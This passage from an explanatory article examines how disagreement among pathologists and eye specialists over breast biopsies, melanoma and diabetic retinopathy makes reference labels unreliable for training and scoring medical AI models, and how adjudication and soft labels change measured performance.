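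Of the 50 women told that they have atypia, the panel would confirm the diagnosis for 19, or 38%. It would call 27 of the other biopsies benign and 4 DCIS. Benign biopsies are more than 16 times as common as atypia, so even a small rate of overcalling produces more false atypia diagnoses than true ones. The share of benign biopsies called atypia, 4.1%, is again lower than in the test set, where it was 9.7%. At the test-set rate, the panel would confirm only 22% of atypia diagnoses.

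In practice, pathologists call benign biopsies atypia more often than they call atypia benign, because far more biopsies are benign. The opposite mistake was more common in the test set. The panel would confirm about 70% of DCIS diagnoses and reclassify 11.8% as invasive. The 11.8% depends heavily on the one case with the tiny invasive area, which many participants called DCIS. The panel did not expect that area to change treatment much.

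For a developer who takes labels from single readings like these, the overall 92% is a poor guide, just as the total error rate is in radiology. Most slides labelled "atypia" would be benign by the panel's standard, and about half of the panel's atypia cases would be labelled something else.

### Objections to the study

Many pathologists thought the 2015 study made them look worse than they are. In *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, the laboratory trade magazine CLP interviewed three of them. One, David Dabbs of the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the researchers had weighted the test towards borderline lesions, many of which have no definitive diagnosis. This is a good objection to quoting 75% as an everyday accuracy rate, and the 2016 reweighting largely corrects for this. The weighting does not explain the 48% agreement on atypia,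 since including more atypia slides does not in itself make each one harder to diagnose. The study also over-represented women in their forties and women with dense breasts, but agreement hardly differed by age and was only four percentage points lower for denser breasts.

Dabbs's other main objection was that pathologists never diagnose from one slide. They can cut deeper into the tissue, apply special stains and look at the patient's scans. This extra evidence would probably settle some disagreements. But the panel had chosen the slide that best represented its diagnosis in each case, which should have made the task easier than reading a slide picked at random. Missing slides are also unlikely to explain the self-disagreement in the 2017 trial, because the pathologists had the same evidence both times. The restriction may be realistic for AI, since a model that receives one slide has no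 more evidence than these pathologists had. However, a label from a hospital record may reflect slides and stains that the model never receives.

Dabbs also pointed out that when a needle biopsy could be either atypia or low-grade DCIS, pathologists often choose atypia deliberately. They know that a surgeon will then remove the whole lesion, and that they can make the more serious diagnosis later with better evidence. A label taken from the record therefore partly reflects a decision about what should happen next. Participants in the 2015 study had no instructions on whether to consider treatment in this way, so some of the disagreement may have been about how to use the categories rather than what was on the slide.

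Eric Walk, the chief medical officer of Roche Diagnostics's tissue business, objected that 95% of the participants had no fellowship training in breast pathology. Specialists agree more often, but they still disagree about difficult cases. El Sheikh and colleagues asked 13 British and Irish breast specialists whether each of 10 difficult biopsies showed atypia. Their average agreement was 64%, with a kappa of 0.22. After two meetings to discuss the cases, agreement rose to 77% and kappa to 0.6, although fewer specialists took part by then.

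The discussions also showed why some disputes persisted. Some specialists treated a loss of the cells' normal orientation as evidence of atypia, while others treated it as evidence against. On one biopsy, the specialists voted 10 to 3 in favour of atypia before the meetings and 6 to 3 against it afterwards. The researchers had chosen these cases because a local group of pathologists could not agree on them, so the figures are weak evidence about routine work. But they suggest that more expertise will not remove the disagreement while the definition of atypia leaves room for it.

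### Second opinions

The participants could not ask for help, but Davidson points out in *Take two*, a BMJ editorial, that "most pathologists do not work alone." *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much a second opinion would have helped. It used the existing 6,900 readings to simulate every possible combination of first, second and third pathologist for each slide, more than five million in all. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third broke the tie, and if all three differed, the simulation took the middle diagnosis.

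The 12 strategies differed in which cases received a second opinion and who gave it. The table gives the results for four of them alongside the rate for a single reading.

| Who receives a second opinion | Readings that differ from the panel |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 24.7% |
| Only cases first called invasive | 23.9% |
| Cases where the first pathologist wanted one or policy required it | 19.2% |
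| Every case | 18.1% |
| Every case, with only high-volume pathologists reading | 14.3% |

Six other strategies based on the first diagnosis, or on how difficult the case seemed, fell between 19.2% and 23.9%. High-volume pathologists, who saw at least 10 breast biopsies a week, differed from the panel in 21.5% of single readings, so part of the advantage in the last row comes from choosing better readers. The remaining two strategies began with low-volume pathologists, who differed from the panel in 26.4% of single readings. Having high-volume colleagues check their work produced the largest improvement of any strategy.

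Getting second opinions only on invasive diagnoses, which pathologists already agree on, was the only strategy without a statistically significant benefit. About two-thirds of US pathology laboratories have a second-opinion policy, and most of those policies require a second opinion for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. This requirement may still be sensible, given how much treatment depends on the diagnosis, but it does little to improve diagnoses in the categories where pathologists disagree most.

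Second opinions were good at removing isolated overcalls. When every diagnosis of atypia or worse received a second opinion, the share of benign slides that pathologists overcalled fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. The share of atypia slides they misclassified fell by a smaller proportion, from 52% to 34% under the best strategy, because voting helps only when most readers lean towards the reference diagnosis. If three pathologists each have a 35% chance of calling a slide benign, a 48% chance of calling it atypia and a 17% chance of calling it something worse, their combined diagnosis will be atypia only 64% of the time.

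Asking for a second opinion only when in doubt can also miss diagnoses that the panel would reject. CancerNetwork's *Substantial Variation in Breast Biopsy Diagnoses for Atypia, DCIS Cases* reports that the panel would often reject a diagnosis of atypia whether or not the pathologist had considered it borderline or wanted a second opinion. The simulation assumed that each pathologist read independently. In practice, a second reader often knows the first diagnosis and may defer to it, so the true benefit could be smaller than simulated. It could also be larger, because the two readers may notice something in discussion that neither would have found alone.

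### A model trained on the same biopsies

Mercan, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, used the 240 cases to train and test a diagnostic model. Its methods are dated, but it is a useful example because so much is known about its labels. The three experts had examined digital versions of the slides and marked 428 regions that supported their agreed diagnoses. A neural network divided each region into types of tissue, such as normal connective tissue or abnormal duct lining. A simpler program then used the amounts and arrangement of these tissues to make three decisions in turn.

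The researchers compared the results with those of 87 pathologists who had read the same cases on a screen. The table uses the better of the model's two methods for the first decision and its method based on duct structure for the others.

| Decision | Model's sensitivity | Model's specificity | Pathologists' sensitivity | Pathologists' specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invasive cancer or not | 70% | 95% | 84% | 99% |
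| Atypia or DCIS rather than benign | 85% | 45% | 72% | 62% |
| DCIS rather than atypia | 89% | 80% | 70% | 82% |

The model missed 30% of the invasive regions and flagged more than half of the benign ones as atypia or DCIS. Ordinary benign biopsies are so common that a false positive rate near that would make the model unusable on its own. It was more successful at separating DCIS from atypia, which it did correctly 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the pathologists.

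The comparison favoured the model in two ways. The experts had already found the important regions for it, while the pathologists had to search the whole slide. The model had also trained on the panel's labels, which the pathologists had never seen, so it could learn where these three experts put the boundary between atypia and DCIS, while the pathologists each used their usual one. The model may have had a third advantage, because the researchers tested it by leaving out one example at a time and many slides supplied several regions. Unless they held out all the regions from a slide together, the model was sometimes tested on slides it had trained on.

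The model predicted the panel's choices between DCIS and atypia well from measurements of tissue structure, so the panel's boundary must follow visible features that a computer can measure. But a model that follows this boundary more closely than most pathologists do is not necessarily better at recognising which women are in danger. A second panel with a stricter view of DCIS might have ranked the model below the pathologists on the same slides.

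Elmore and colleagues explain why it is difficult to find out which diagnosis was right by following the patients. Doctors remove suspicious tissue, treat the patient and monitor her more closely, all of which affect what happens next. If a woman diagnosed with DCIS never develops invasive cancer, the treatment may have worked or the lesion may never have been dangerous. The group that did the 2016 reweighting accepts, as quoted in The ASCO Post, that for lesions in this grey area "there is not always a 'right' or 'wrong' diagnosis". The group later ran a similar study of skin biopsies, where the experts had even more trouble agreeing on a reference diagnosis.

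## Suspected melanoma: when experts disagree about the reference diagnosis

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. A doctor who suspects it usually cuts out some or all of the lesion and sends it to a pathologist. Developers of skin cancer AI generally treat the pathologist's diagnosis as the reference standard. For example, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that a system in use in Britain's National Health Service had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. Both figures are percentages of the cancers that pathologists diagnosed.

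A biopsy shows the individual cells and how deep they go, but pathologists have to place what they see on a scale, as they do with breast tissue. The scale runs from ordinary moles, through moles with increasingly abnormal cells, to melanoma in situ, which is confined to the outer layer of the skin, and then invasive melanoma, which has grown deeper. The thicker an invasive melanoma is, the more likely it is to spread.

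### Readings by 187 American pathologists

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, tested 187 pathologists from 10 US states on 240 skin biopsies. Each read 48 biopsies, one slide per case, so 36 to 39 pathologists judged each slide. The pathologists knew the patient's age, the type of biopsy and where on the body it came from.

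The pathologists chose from 56 diagnostic terms and used an average of 10 different terms for the same slide. Many of these differences would not affect treatment, so the researchers grouped the terms into five classes by how much more skin a surgeon should remove. A panel of three experienced skin pathologists set the main reference diagnosis.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Further skin to remove | Readings that matched the panel | Same class on a second reading | Diagnoses the panel would confirm in practice |
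| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 92% | 77% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Under 5 mm | 25% | 35% | 26% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 5 mm to 1 cm | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | At least 1 cm | 43% | 63% | 51% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | At least 1 cm | 72% | 83% | 78% |

The first column of percentages sorts slides by the panel's diagnosis, while the other two sort them by the pathologist's own.

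At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without being told they were the same. They put 67% of slides in the same class as before, whereas two different pathologists agreed on 55%. When a pathologist had first chosen class II, the second reading was class I in 26% of cases and class III in 28%.

When the pathologists disagreed with the panel, they usually chose a milder diagnosis. They put 54% of their readings of class III slides in a lower class and only 6% in a higher one. As with atypia in the breast study, this imbalance suggests that the panel had a lower threshold for calling a lesion serious.

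One common way of labelling skin images splits the middle class of this scale. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (2020) describes a collection that labels melanoma in situ as melanoma and severely abnormal moles as benign. Both belong to class III, so two lesions that call for the same treatment can have opposite labels.

### Three reference diagnoses

*Achieving consensus for the histopathologic diagnosis of melanocytic lesions* (Carney, Reisch and colleagues, 2016) describes how the panel reached its diagnoses. As in the breast study, the three experts read the cases independently before discussing their disagreements. They attributed 64.5% of the disagreements to different thresholds and 15.3% to missed findings. In another 18.5%, the experts had seen neighbouring slices of tissue that showed different things.

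For class II, the panel's final diagnosis matched the first opinion of at least two of the three experts in only 64% of cases. In the rest, at most one expert had initially chosen that class. All three acknowledged that their agreement on borderline cases may have been "compromise rather than consensus". It is not surprising, then, that pathologists outside these discussions matched the panel on only 25% of class II readings.

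Elmore and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two other references: the most common diagnosis among the 74 participants with specialist training or certification in skin pathology, and the most common diagnosis among all participants. The results changed somewhat, but in classes II, III and IV more than 40% of readings differed from the reference whichever one they used.

The most informative of these checks is the reference based on all the participants, which labels each slide with their most common diagnosis, so no other set of labels could have produced higher overall agreement. As with the breast biopsies, unusual views on the panel therefore cannot explain the poor results, though this does not show that the panel was right.

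### What the 82.8% estimate means

The test set had a much higher proportion of serious lesions than a pathologist normally sees, so the researchers reweighted the results to match an ordinary mix of biopsies, as the breast study did. They estimated that the panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses, consider 8.0% too severe and consider 9.2% not severe enough.

This overall figure has the same weakness as the total error rate in radiology. It was calculated for a mix in which 83.1% of biopsies belonged to class I, so calling every biopsy class I would score slightly higher. According to the last column of the table, the panel would reject about two-thirds of class III diagnoses and half of class IV diagnoses.

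The panel would move most of those rejected diagnoses only one or two classes, but it would move some much further. By these estimates, pathologists would diagnose invasive melanoma in about 360 of 10,000 biopsies, and the panel would put 58 of these in class I or II. It would also find invasive melanoma in 46 of the roughly 9,100 lesions that pathologists had placed in those two classes. The 58 false alarms make up 16% of the invasive diagnoses, while the 46 missed melanomas make up only 0.5% of the class I and II diagnoses. A model trained on the pathologists' diagnoses to recognize melanoma would therefore have much less reliable positive examples than negative ones.

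### Eight experts and 792 German lesions

*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) used a more natural set of cases. Eight German university hospitals collected suspicious pigmented lesions as they arrived between 2021 and 2023. Eight outside experts, with a median of 34 years' experience, independently read a digital slide of each of the 792 lesions. They also saw the patient's age, sex, skin type and history of melanoma, and the lesion's location.

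The experts could classify a lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (which includes melanoma in situ), mole, or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma.

| Final label | Lesions | All eight agreed | Five to seven agreed | No majority | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
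| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 97 | 65 | 37 | 0.73 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 10 | 57 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Mole | 373 | 238 | 117 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Something else | 147 | 79 | 57 | 11 | 0.81 |
| All lesions | 792 | 424 | 296 | 72 | 0.70 |

The experts disagreed mostly about early disease. Of the 103 invasive melanomas no more than 1 millimetre thick, 34 had no majority diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones. This is a problem for AI labels, since the main reason for using AI is to find melanomas early.

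In the 72 cases without a majority, the panel's most experienced member chose the label. No diagnosis had more than four votes in any of these cases, so at least half the experts had disagreed with the final label. The most experienced member diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, in 28.9% of all lesions, while the lowest rate was 18.8%. This expert labeled 37 of the 72 cases as invasive melanoma.

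That does not prove that the expert was too severe. Lesions on the border between non-invasive and invasive melanoma are likely to split a panel, so many of the 72 may really have been invasive. But a colleague with a stricter view of invasion would probably have labelled fewer of them that way. The 37 lesions that the expert labelled invasive make up 19% of all the invasive melanomas in the dataset, so the choice of expert could greatly affect test results. A model that found every invasive melanoma with majority support, but did not label any of the 37 as invasive, would have a measured sensitivity of 81%. Someone who saw only the published labels could not tell the missing 19% from the other invasive melanomas.

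### Relabelling the hospitals' diagnoses

The hospitals' own pathologists had already diagnosed every lesion, and the panel's label differed in 118 cases, or 14.9%. The hospital had diagnosed invasive melanoma in 53 of these, and the panel changed 27 to non-invasive melanoma, 15 to a mole and 11 to something else. The panel changed only 13 diagnoses from mole or non-invasive melanoma to invasive melanoma. The German panel therefore mostly made diagnoses milder, whereas the American panel was more severe than the pathologists it judged, so expert review does not shift labels in a consistent direction.

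How much the panel's changes matter depends on the labels a developer needs. Many of the 118 changes were between the two kinds of melanoma or between a mole and another harmless growth. If the only labels are "melanoma" and "not melanoma", the changes affect about 7% of the lesions.

The panel relabelled only 5.7% of one hospital's 194 lesions, compared with about 18% at the others. Doctors at that hospital often examined ambiguous lesions with a laser microscope before removing them, and told the pathologists what they had found. Its pathologists routinely used stains that pick out particular proteins when they suspected melanoma or an abnormal mole, and a second person had to check every melanoma diagnosis. Any of these practices could have lowered the rate, as could an easier mix of cases, but the study was not designed to separate their effects.

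The panel had none of those stains and no photographs of the lesions. Some of its corrections may therefore have replaced a better-informed diagnosis with a worse one, although in 11 cases all eight experts independently agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the hospital's. More information seems to make pathologists more consistent. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* (2009), all the pathologists agreed on 36 of 99 lesions without clinical information and on 51 with it. The number of lesions with a consensus diagnosis rose only from 89 to 91, so the information mostly moved dissenters to the consensus.

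### The overdiagnosis argument

Better panels and better stains would make labels more consistent, but in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) raise an objection that would apply even if every pathologist agreed. Adewole Adamson is a dermatologist, and H. Gilbert Welch studies the harms of cancer screening. They start from two meanings of "cancer". Pathologists use the word for a certain appearance under the microscope, while patients and their doctors care about whether the tumour will progress and cause symptoms or death.

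Some lesions look like cancer but would never cause harm. Pathologists label them as cancer, and a model trained on those labels learns to flag similar lesions. The test then counts each one the model flags as a success. A fast and cheap model could also encourage doctors to examine more people and so find more of these lesions, as Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* explains. The model could therefore increase overdiagnosis while scoring perfectly against its reference standard.

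How much the argument matters in practice depends on how common harmless melanomas are, which nobody knows precisely. Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, report that diagnoses of melanoma in situ have risen sharply in several rich countries without a proportional rise in deaths. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but earlier removal of dangerous lesions could also hold down deaths. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies in which estimates of the overdiagnosed share ranged from 29% to 60%. The range is wide partly because researchers lack unscreened populations for comparison and do not know how untreated early melanomas behave.

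*Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes more direct evidence that pathologists' threshold for diagnosing melanoma has moved. In a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, pathologists re-examined lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis, and classified about a third of those once called abnormal moles as melanoma. If a developer combines old and new hospital records, the same diagnosis may therefore reflect two different standards.

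Hiring more specialised readers could make the problem worse. In a later study of 338 pathologists, with the same number of skin biopsies as the 2017 study, specialists in skin pathology tended to give more severe diagnoses than general pathologists (The Hospitalist, 2023). The specialists may be right more often, in which case their labels would save lives. Their agreement with an expert panel cannot show whether they are, because the panel also consists of specialists. Awareness of overdiagnosis does not seem to help much either. *Many pathologists agree overdiagnosis of skin cancer happens* (UW News, 2022) describes a survey in which believing that overdiagnosis occurs did not change how specialists diagnosed.

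### Molecular tests and patient outcomes

One obvious response is to use something more objective than appearance, such as mutations in the tumour's DNA. In *The Impact of Next‐Generation Sequencing on Interobserver Agreement and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jeyakumar, Addo and colleagues (2025) asked 32 experts to diagnose 39 difficult lesions of a type that is hard to tell apart from melanoma, first without and then with each lesion's genetic profile. Agreement on whether a lesion was melanoma rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.51.

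After seeing the genetic results, the experts changed 132 votes towards the reference diagnosis and 86 away from it. Two patients later developed large tumours in their lymph nodes, which makes their original diagnoses unusually easy to check. The share of experts diagnosing melanoma rose from 72% to 91% for one of these patients once they had the genetic results, but fell from 78% to 72% for the other.

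Nine specialists who had seen the genetic data made the reference diagnosis. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect experts using the same new evidence as those specialists. Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres (2021), in *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, describe a wider problem with validating molecular tests. A test validated only on clear cases adds nothing to what pathologists can already do. If researchers use ambiguous cases, a perfect test will appear to fail whenever the pathologists' labels are wrong, so with 20% of the labels wrong it would appear to be 80% accurate.

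Labels based on patient outcomes would avoid this circularity and answer Adamson and Welch directly, but they would reveal missed melanomas far more easily than overdiagnosed ones. If a supposed mole spreads to the lymph nodes, the diagnosis was wrong. But treatment obscures the outcome, as it does with DCIS, so when a patient stays well after surgery for a supposed melanoma, it is hard to tell whether the lesion was ever dangerous.

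Follow-up also has to be long. In the sequencing study, the average follow-up was 18 months for the melanoma patients with available records and 10 months for the others, which is too short to show that a lesion was harmless. At the time of their review, Deacon and colleagues found no large randomised trials with long follow-up that compared a molecular test for melanoma with standard care.

A more modest reform is to make the categories reflect risk. The revision of the five-class scheme in *Revision of the Melanocytic Pathology Assessment Tool and Hierarchy for Diagnosis* (Barnhill, Elder and colleagues, 2023) has a separate class for low-risk invasive melanomas under 0.8 millimetres thick. Developers could at least report a model's performance on these lesions separately. In *AI Dermatology's Unfulfilled Promise*, Zeuner and Brinker (2026) point out that studies of melanoma AI routinely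 cite early detection as their purpose but rarely test for it beyond measuring overall accuracy.

### A label for disagreement

Adamson and Welch propose keeping the disagreement in the data. In a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they suggest having a diverse panel of pathologists examine every biopsy used for training. Each biopsy would get one of three labels: everyone agrees it is cancer, everyone agrees it is not, or the panel disagrees. They argue that patients in the third group should be more optimistic about their prognosis, and that doctors could investigate gentler treatment for them. The German results fit this idea, since the experts were much more divided over thin melanomas, which are less likely to spread.

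Some lesions are uncertain because the pathologist lacked evidence or experience, and labelling them permanently "uncertain" would be a mistake. Ronchi, Pagliuca and colleagues (2021), in *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, studied 121 lesions that other centres had sent to a specialist unit in Naples. The original pathologists had called 15 borderline or indeterminate. After cutting more slices, using further stains and discussing the cases, the specialists gave 13 of those 15 a definite diagnosis, which was melanoma in 8 cases. We don't know whether all 13 diagnoses were correct, but a developer would want this extra review done before putting a lesion in the disputed group.

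The size of that group also depends on how many pathologists are on the panel. Suppose each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a particular lesion cancer. Three pathologists would all call it cancer 73% of the time, but eight would do so only 43% of the time. So the same lesion could easily be labeled "agreed cancer" in one dataset and "disputed" in another.

Recording the share of pathologists who chose each diagnosis reduces this problem, because a larger panel then gives a more precise estimate instead of a stricter test. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) scored models against these shares, called soft labels, on several sets of medical images. They found that the models' ranking often changed, sometimes including which came first. A soft label still records opinions about appearance, so if all eight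 pathologists call a harmless lesion melanoma, its recorded probability of melanoma is 100%.

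## Retinal photographs: how settling disagreements changes a model's score

A soft label keeps the readers' disagreement in the data, whereas adjudication settles it. Researchers at Google used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to measure how much adjudication changes a model's score.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina's small blood vessels. It can cause blindness but is treatable if doctors find it early, so people with diabetes have regular screening photographs. Graders usually sort these into five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Mihai and Groza, 2025) lists the signs that separate the grades. Mild disease has only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that look like red dots. Moderate disease has further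 signs, such as small haemorrhages (bleeds) or yellowish deposits called hard exudates. A retina with more than 20 haemorrhages in every quarter is severe, and in proliferative disease abnormal new vessels grow.

Screening programmes commonly refer patients graded moderate or worse to a specialist. A referral can therefore depend on whether the grader takes a single red dot for a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

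In 2016, Google published a model it had trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by ophthalmologists (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, 2026). At the more sensitive of its two settings, the model had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% for referable disease on American photographs, and 96.1% and 93.9% on French ones (Brant, Singh and colleagues, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). The reference standard was a majority vote of ophthalmologists who had not discussed the images, so these figures measure how closely the model matched that vote.

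### Three specialists before and after discussion

The following year, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examined how reliable such a vote is. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs from a screening network. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade. They finally agreed that 210 of the 1,813 gradable photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

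Working alone, the specialists found 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of those 210 photographs. Each had a specificity of about 99%, so they rarely raised false alarms. A majority vote of their first grades found 88.1%, and the specialists identified the other 25 (11.9%) only after discussion. The table compares the vote with the agreed grade.

| Grade agreed after discussion | Photographs | Vote gave the same grade | Vote was too low | Vote was too high |
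| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | 0 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 1,813 | 1,700 | 97 | 16 |

Discussion changed only 6% of the grades, nearly always to a more severe grade. The vote had labelled almost half of the mild cases and 22 of the 25 missed referable cases "none", so most of the missed referable cases were not borderline between mild and moderate. One specialist had noticed something that the others overlooked or dismissed, and was outvoted. In a discussion, that specialist can point to the lesion, as the radiologists did with overlooked fractures on chest films.

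Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs. Their majority vote found 83.8% of the moderate or worse cases. Across all grades, it differed from the specialists' agreed grade on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist judged the likely cause of each difference. The most common was a missed microaneurysm, in 36%. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion, and in most of these the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade. In 16%, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. The specialists gave the higher grade in 16 of these cases and the ophthalmologists in 14, which suggests that a photograph may not always show enough to tell the two lesions apart.

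The specialists also found that the scale was vague in places. For example, it was unclear whether a photograph centred on the middle of the retina, with many haemorrhages, should be graded moderate or severe. They agreed on tighter definitions as they went along, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors typically are in everyday practice. So some of the grades they changed were reasonable readings of a loose definition rather than errors.

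### The same improvements, measured twice

Krause and colleagues then compared a close copy of the 2016 model with two later versions. The first used higher-resolution photographs. The second, the full new model, also used more training images and a newer type of neural network, and it averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. They scored all three models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The table gives the results for moderate or worse disease.

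| Model | AUC against the specialists' vote | AUC against their adjudicated grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Same model, higher resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Total gain | 0.034 | 0.044 |

The models and photographs were identical in both columns, but the improvement looks about 30% larger against the adjudicated grades because the old model scored slightly higher against the vote, while the new model scored the same against both. The two gains differ by 0.010, which is small for a test with 210 referable cases, and on its own it would be weak evidence that the reference standard matters.

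The results for mild or worse disease are more convincing. Raising the resolution improved the AUC by less than 0.01 when the model was scored against the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was scored against the adjudicated grades. Microaneurysms probably explain the difference. One might fill a pixel or less at the old resolution of 299 by 299 pixels, but it fills about seven at 779 by 779. The higher-resolution model could detect lesions that the old one could not, but the vote had labelled many of those retinas "none", so the model's correct answers were counted as false positives. A developer who had only the vote might have concluded that higher resolution was not worth the extra computation.

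Adjudicated grades also gave narrower confidence intervals, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the model had really helped.

Krause and colleagues deliberately set the full model to be sensitive, as is usual for screening. At that setting, it missed 6 of the 210 referable cases and raised 123 false alarms, while the specialists' vote missed 25 and raised 10. Across all settings, the researchers judged the model about as good as an individual ophthalmologist or retina specialist.

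### Ordinary labels for training, adjudicated labels for tuning

Adjudication takes too much of specialists' time to use on a whole training set. Krause and colleagues trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs with unadjudicated labels from the screening network's graders and from ophthalmologists. The two groups might not grade alike, so the model learned to predict each group's grade separately. They used adjudicated grades for another 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the size of the training set.

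They used this small set for tuning, or choosing the settings that a model does not learn for itself, such as the image resolution and how large a correction it makes after each mistake. The developer trains many versions with different settings on the ordinary labels, scores each on the tuning set and keeps the best. One mistaken label among the 1.6 million ordinary ones has little influence, but if the graders who labelled the tuning set habitually missed microaneurysms, the developer could choose the wrong resolution.

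This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time. Krause and colleagues credit it with substantially improving the model, but they did not tune a comparison model on ordinary labels, so most of the gain might have come from the larger training set and the newer network. They also left open how much better the model would be if the training labels were adjudicated too.

### How far to trust the agreed grade

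The specialists' sensitivities compare their first grades with a consensus they reached themselves. As with the breast pathology panel, this favours them, and it favours their majority vote even more, since two specialists who already agree will often win the discussion. The specialists also re-examined only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If all three overlooked the same microaneurysm, the photograph kept its wrong grade and the vote counted as correct. Both problems make the majority vote look more accurate than it was, so it probably missed more than 11.9% of the referable disease.

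The agreed grade may also reflect the opinion of the most persuasive specialist. One specialist's first grades matched the final ones with a weighted kappa of 0.91, as high as the vote's, while the other two scored 0.80 and 0.82. That specialist may have been the most accurate or just the most persuasive, and the study does not provide a way to determine which.

A second panel would help, because persuasion unrelated to the image should lead different panels to different answers. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, did something similar with photographs of 129 eyes and a finer 12-step scale. They ran each of three grading methods (a single reader, majority voting and adjudication) twice from start to finish. In their version of adjudication, two people graded each eye and a senior colleague settled any disagreement.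 All three methods were highly repeatable, with weighted kappas above 0.8, and voting was the most repeatable. But voting left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for each of the other two methods. Losing difficult eyes may have raised voting's kappa, and Domalpally and colleagues still recommend adjudication. Repeatability is also a limited test, since a vote that always misses faint microaneurysms will make the same error both times.

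Discussion cannot supply evidence that the photograph lacks. Diabetic macular oedema is swelling at the macula, the centre of the retina, and is a major cause of sight loss in diabetes. An ordinary flat photograph does not directly show how thick the retina is, so graders look for hard exudates near the macula instead. Some of the specialists in the Krause study had initially accepted exudates up to twice as far from the centre as the others did. They could agree on a distance, but they still could not tell from this whether the retina was swollen.

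Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, can measure its thickness. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, used OCT to check three retina specialists' grades of 1,033 photographs from a Thai eye clinic. The specialists found 82% to 85% of the eyes with oedema at the centre of the macula, but their specificity was only 45% to 50%, so they also flagged at least half of the eyes without it. All three made this error at similar rates, so adjudicating their grades would probably not have corrected it.

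The researchers also trained a model on photographs from the same clinic, using labels from the OCT scans, and it reached a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. The photographs evidently contained signs of swelling that the specialists were not using. If the researchers had scored this model against the specialists' grades, many of its correct answers would have counted as errors. The model missed more cases on a second set of 990 American photographs, where its sensitivity was 57%, close to the human graders' 55%. Its specificity was still higher than theirs, at 91% compared with 79%.

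### Predicting which photographs experts will dispute

Disputed photographs are often a small part of a test set, but a model's score on them depends heavily on how researchers settle the dispute. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022) describes three specialists who agreed on whether to refer 309 patients and split two to one on another 26. IDx-DR, a commercial system, matched the majority on 12 of the 26 and the dissenter on 14. Scoring by majority vote counts those 14 as errors, but the Krause results show that the dissenter is sometimes correct.

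If a model could identify such photographs in advance, a developer could send only those to a panel. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to do this on retinal photographs that several doctors had graded. One of their measures of disagreement is

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of doctors who chose each of the five grades. This is the probability that two grades drawn at random from those shares will differ. If two doctors say "mild" and one says "moderate", it is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44.

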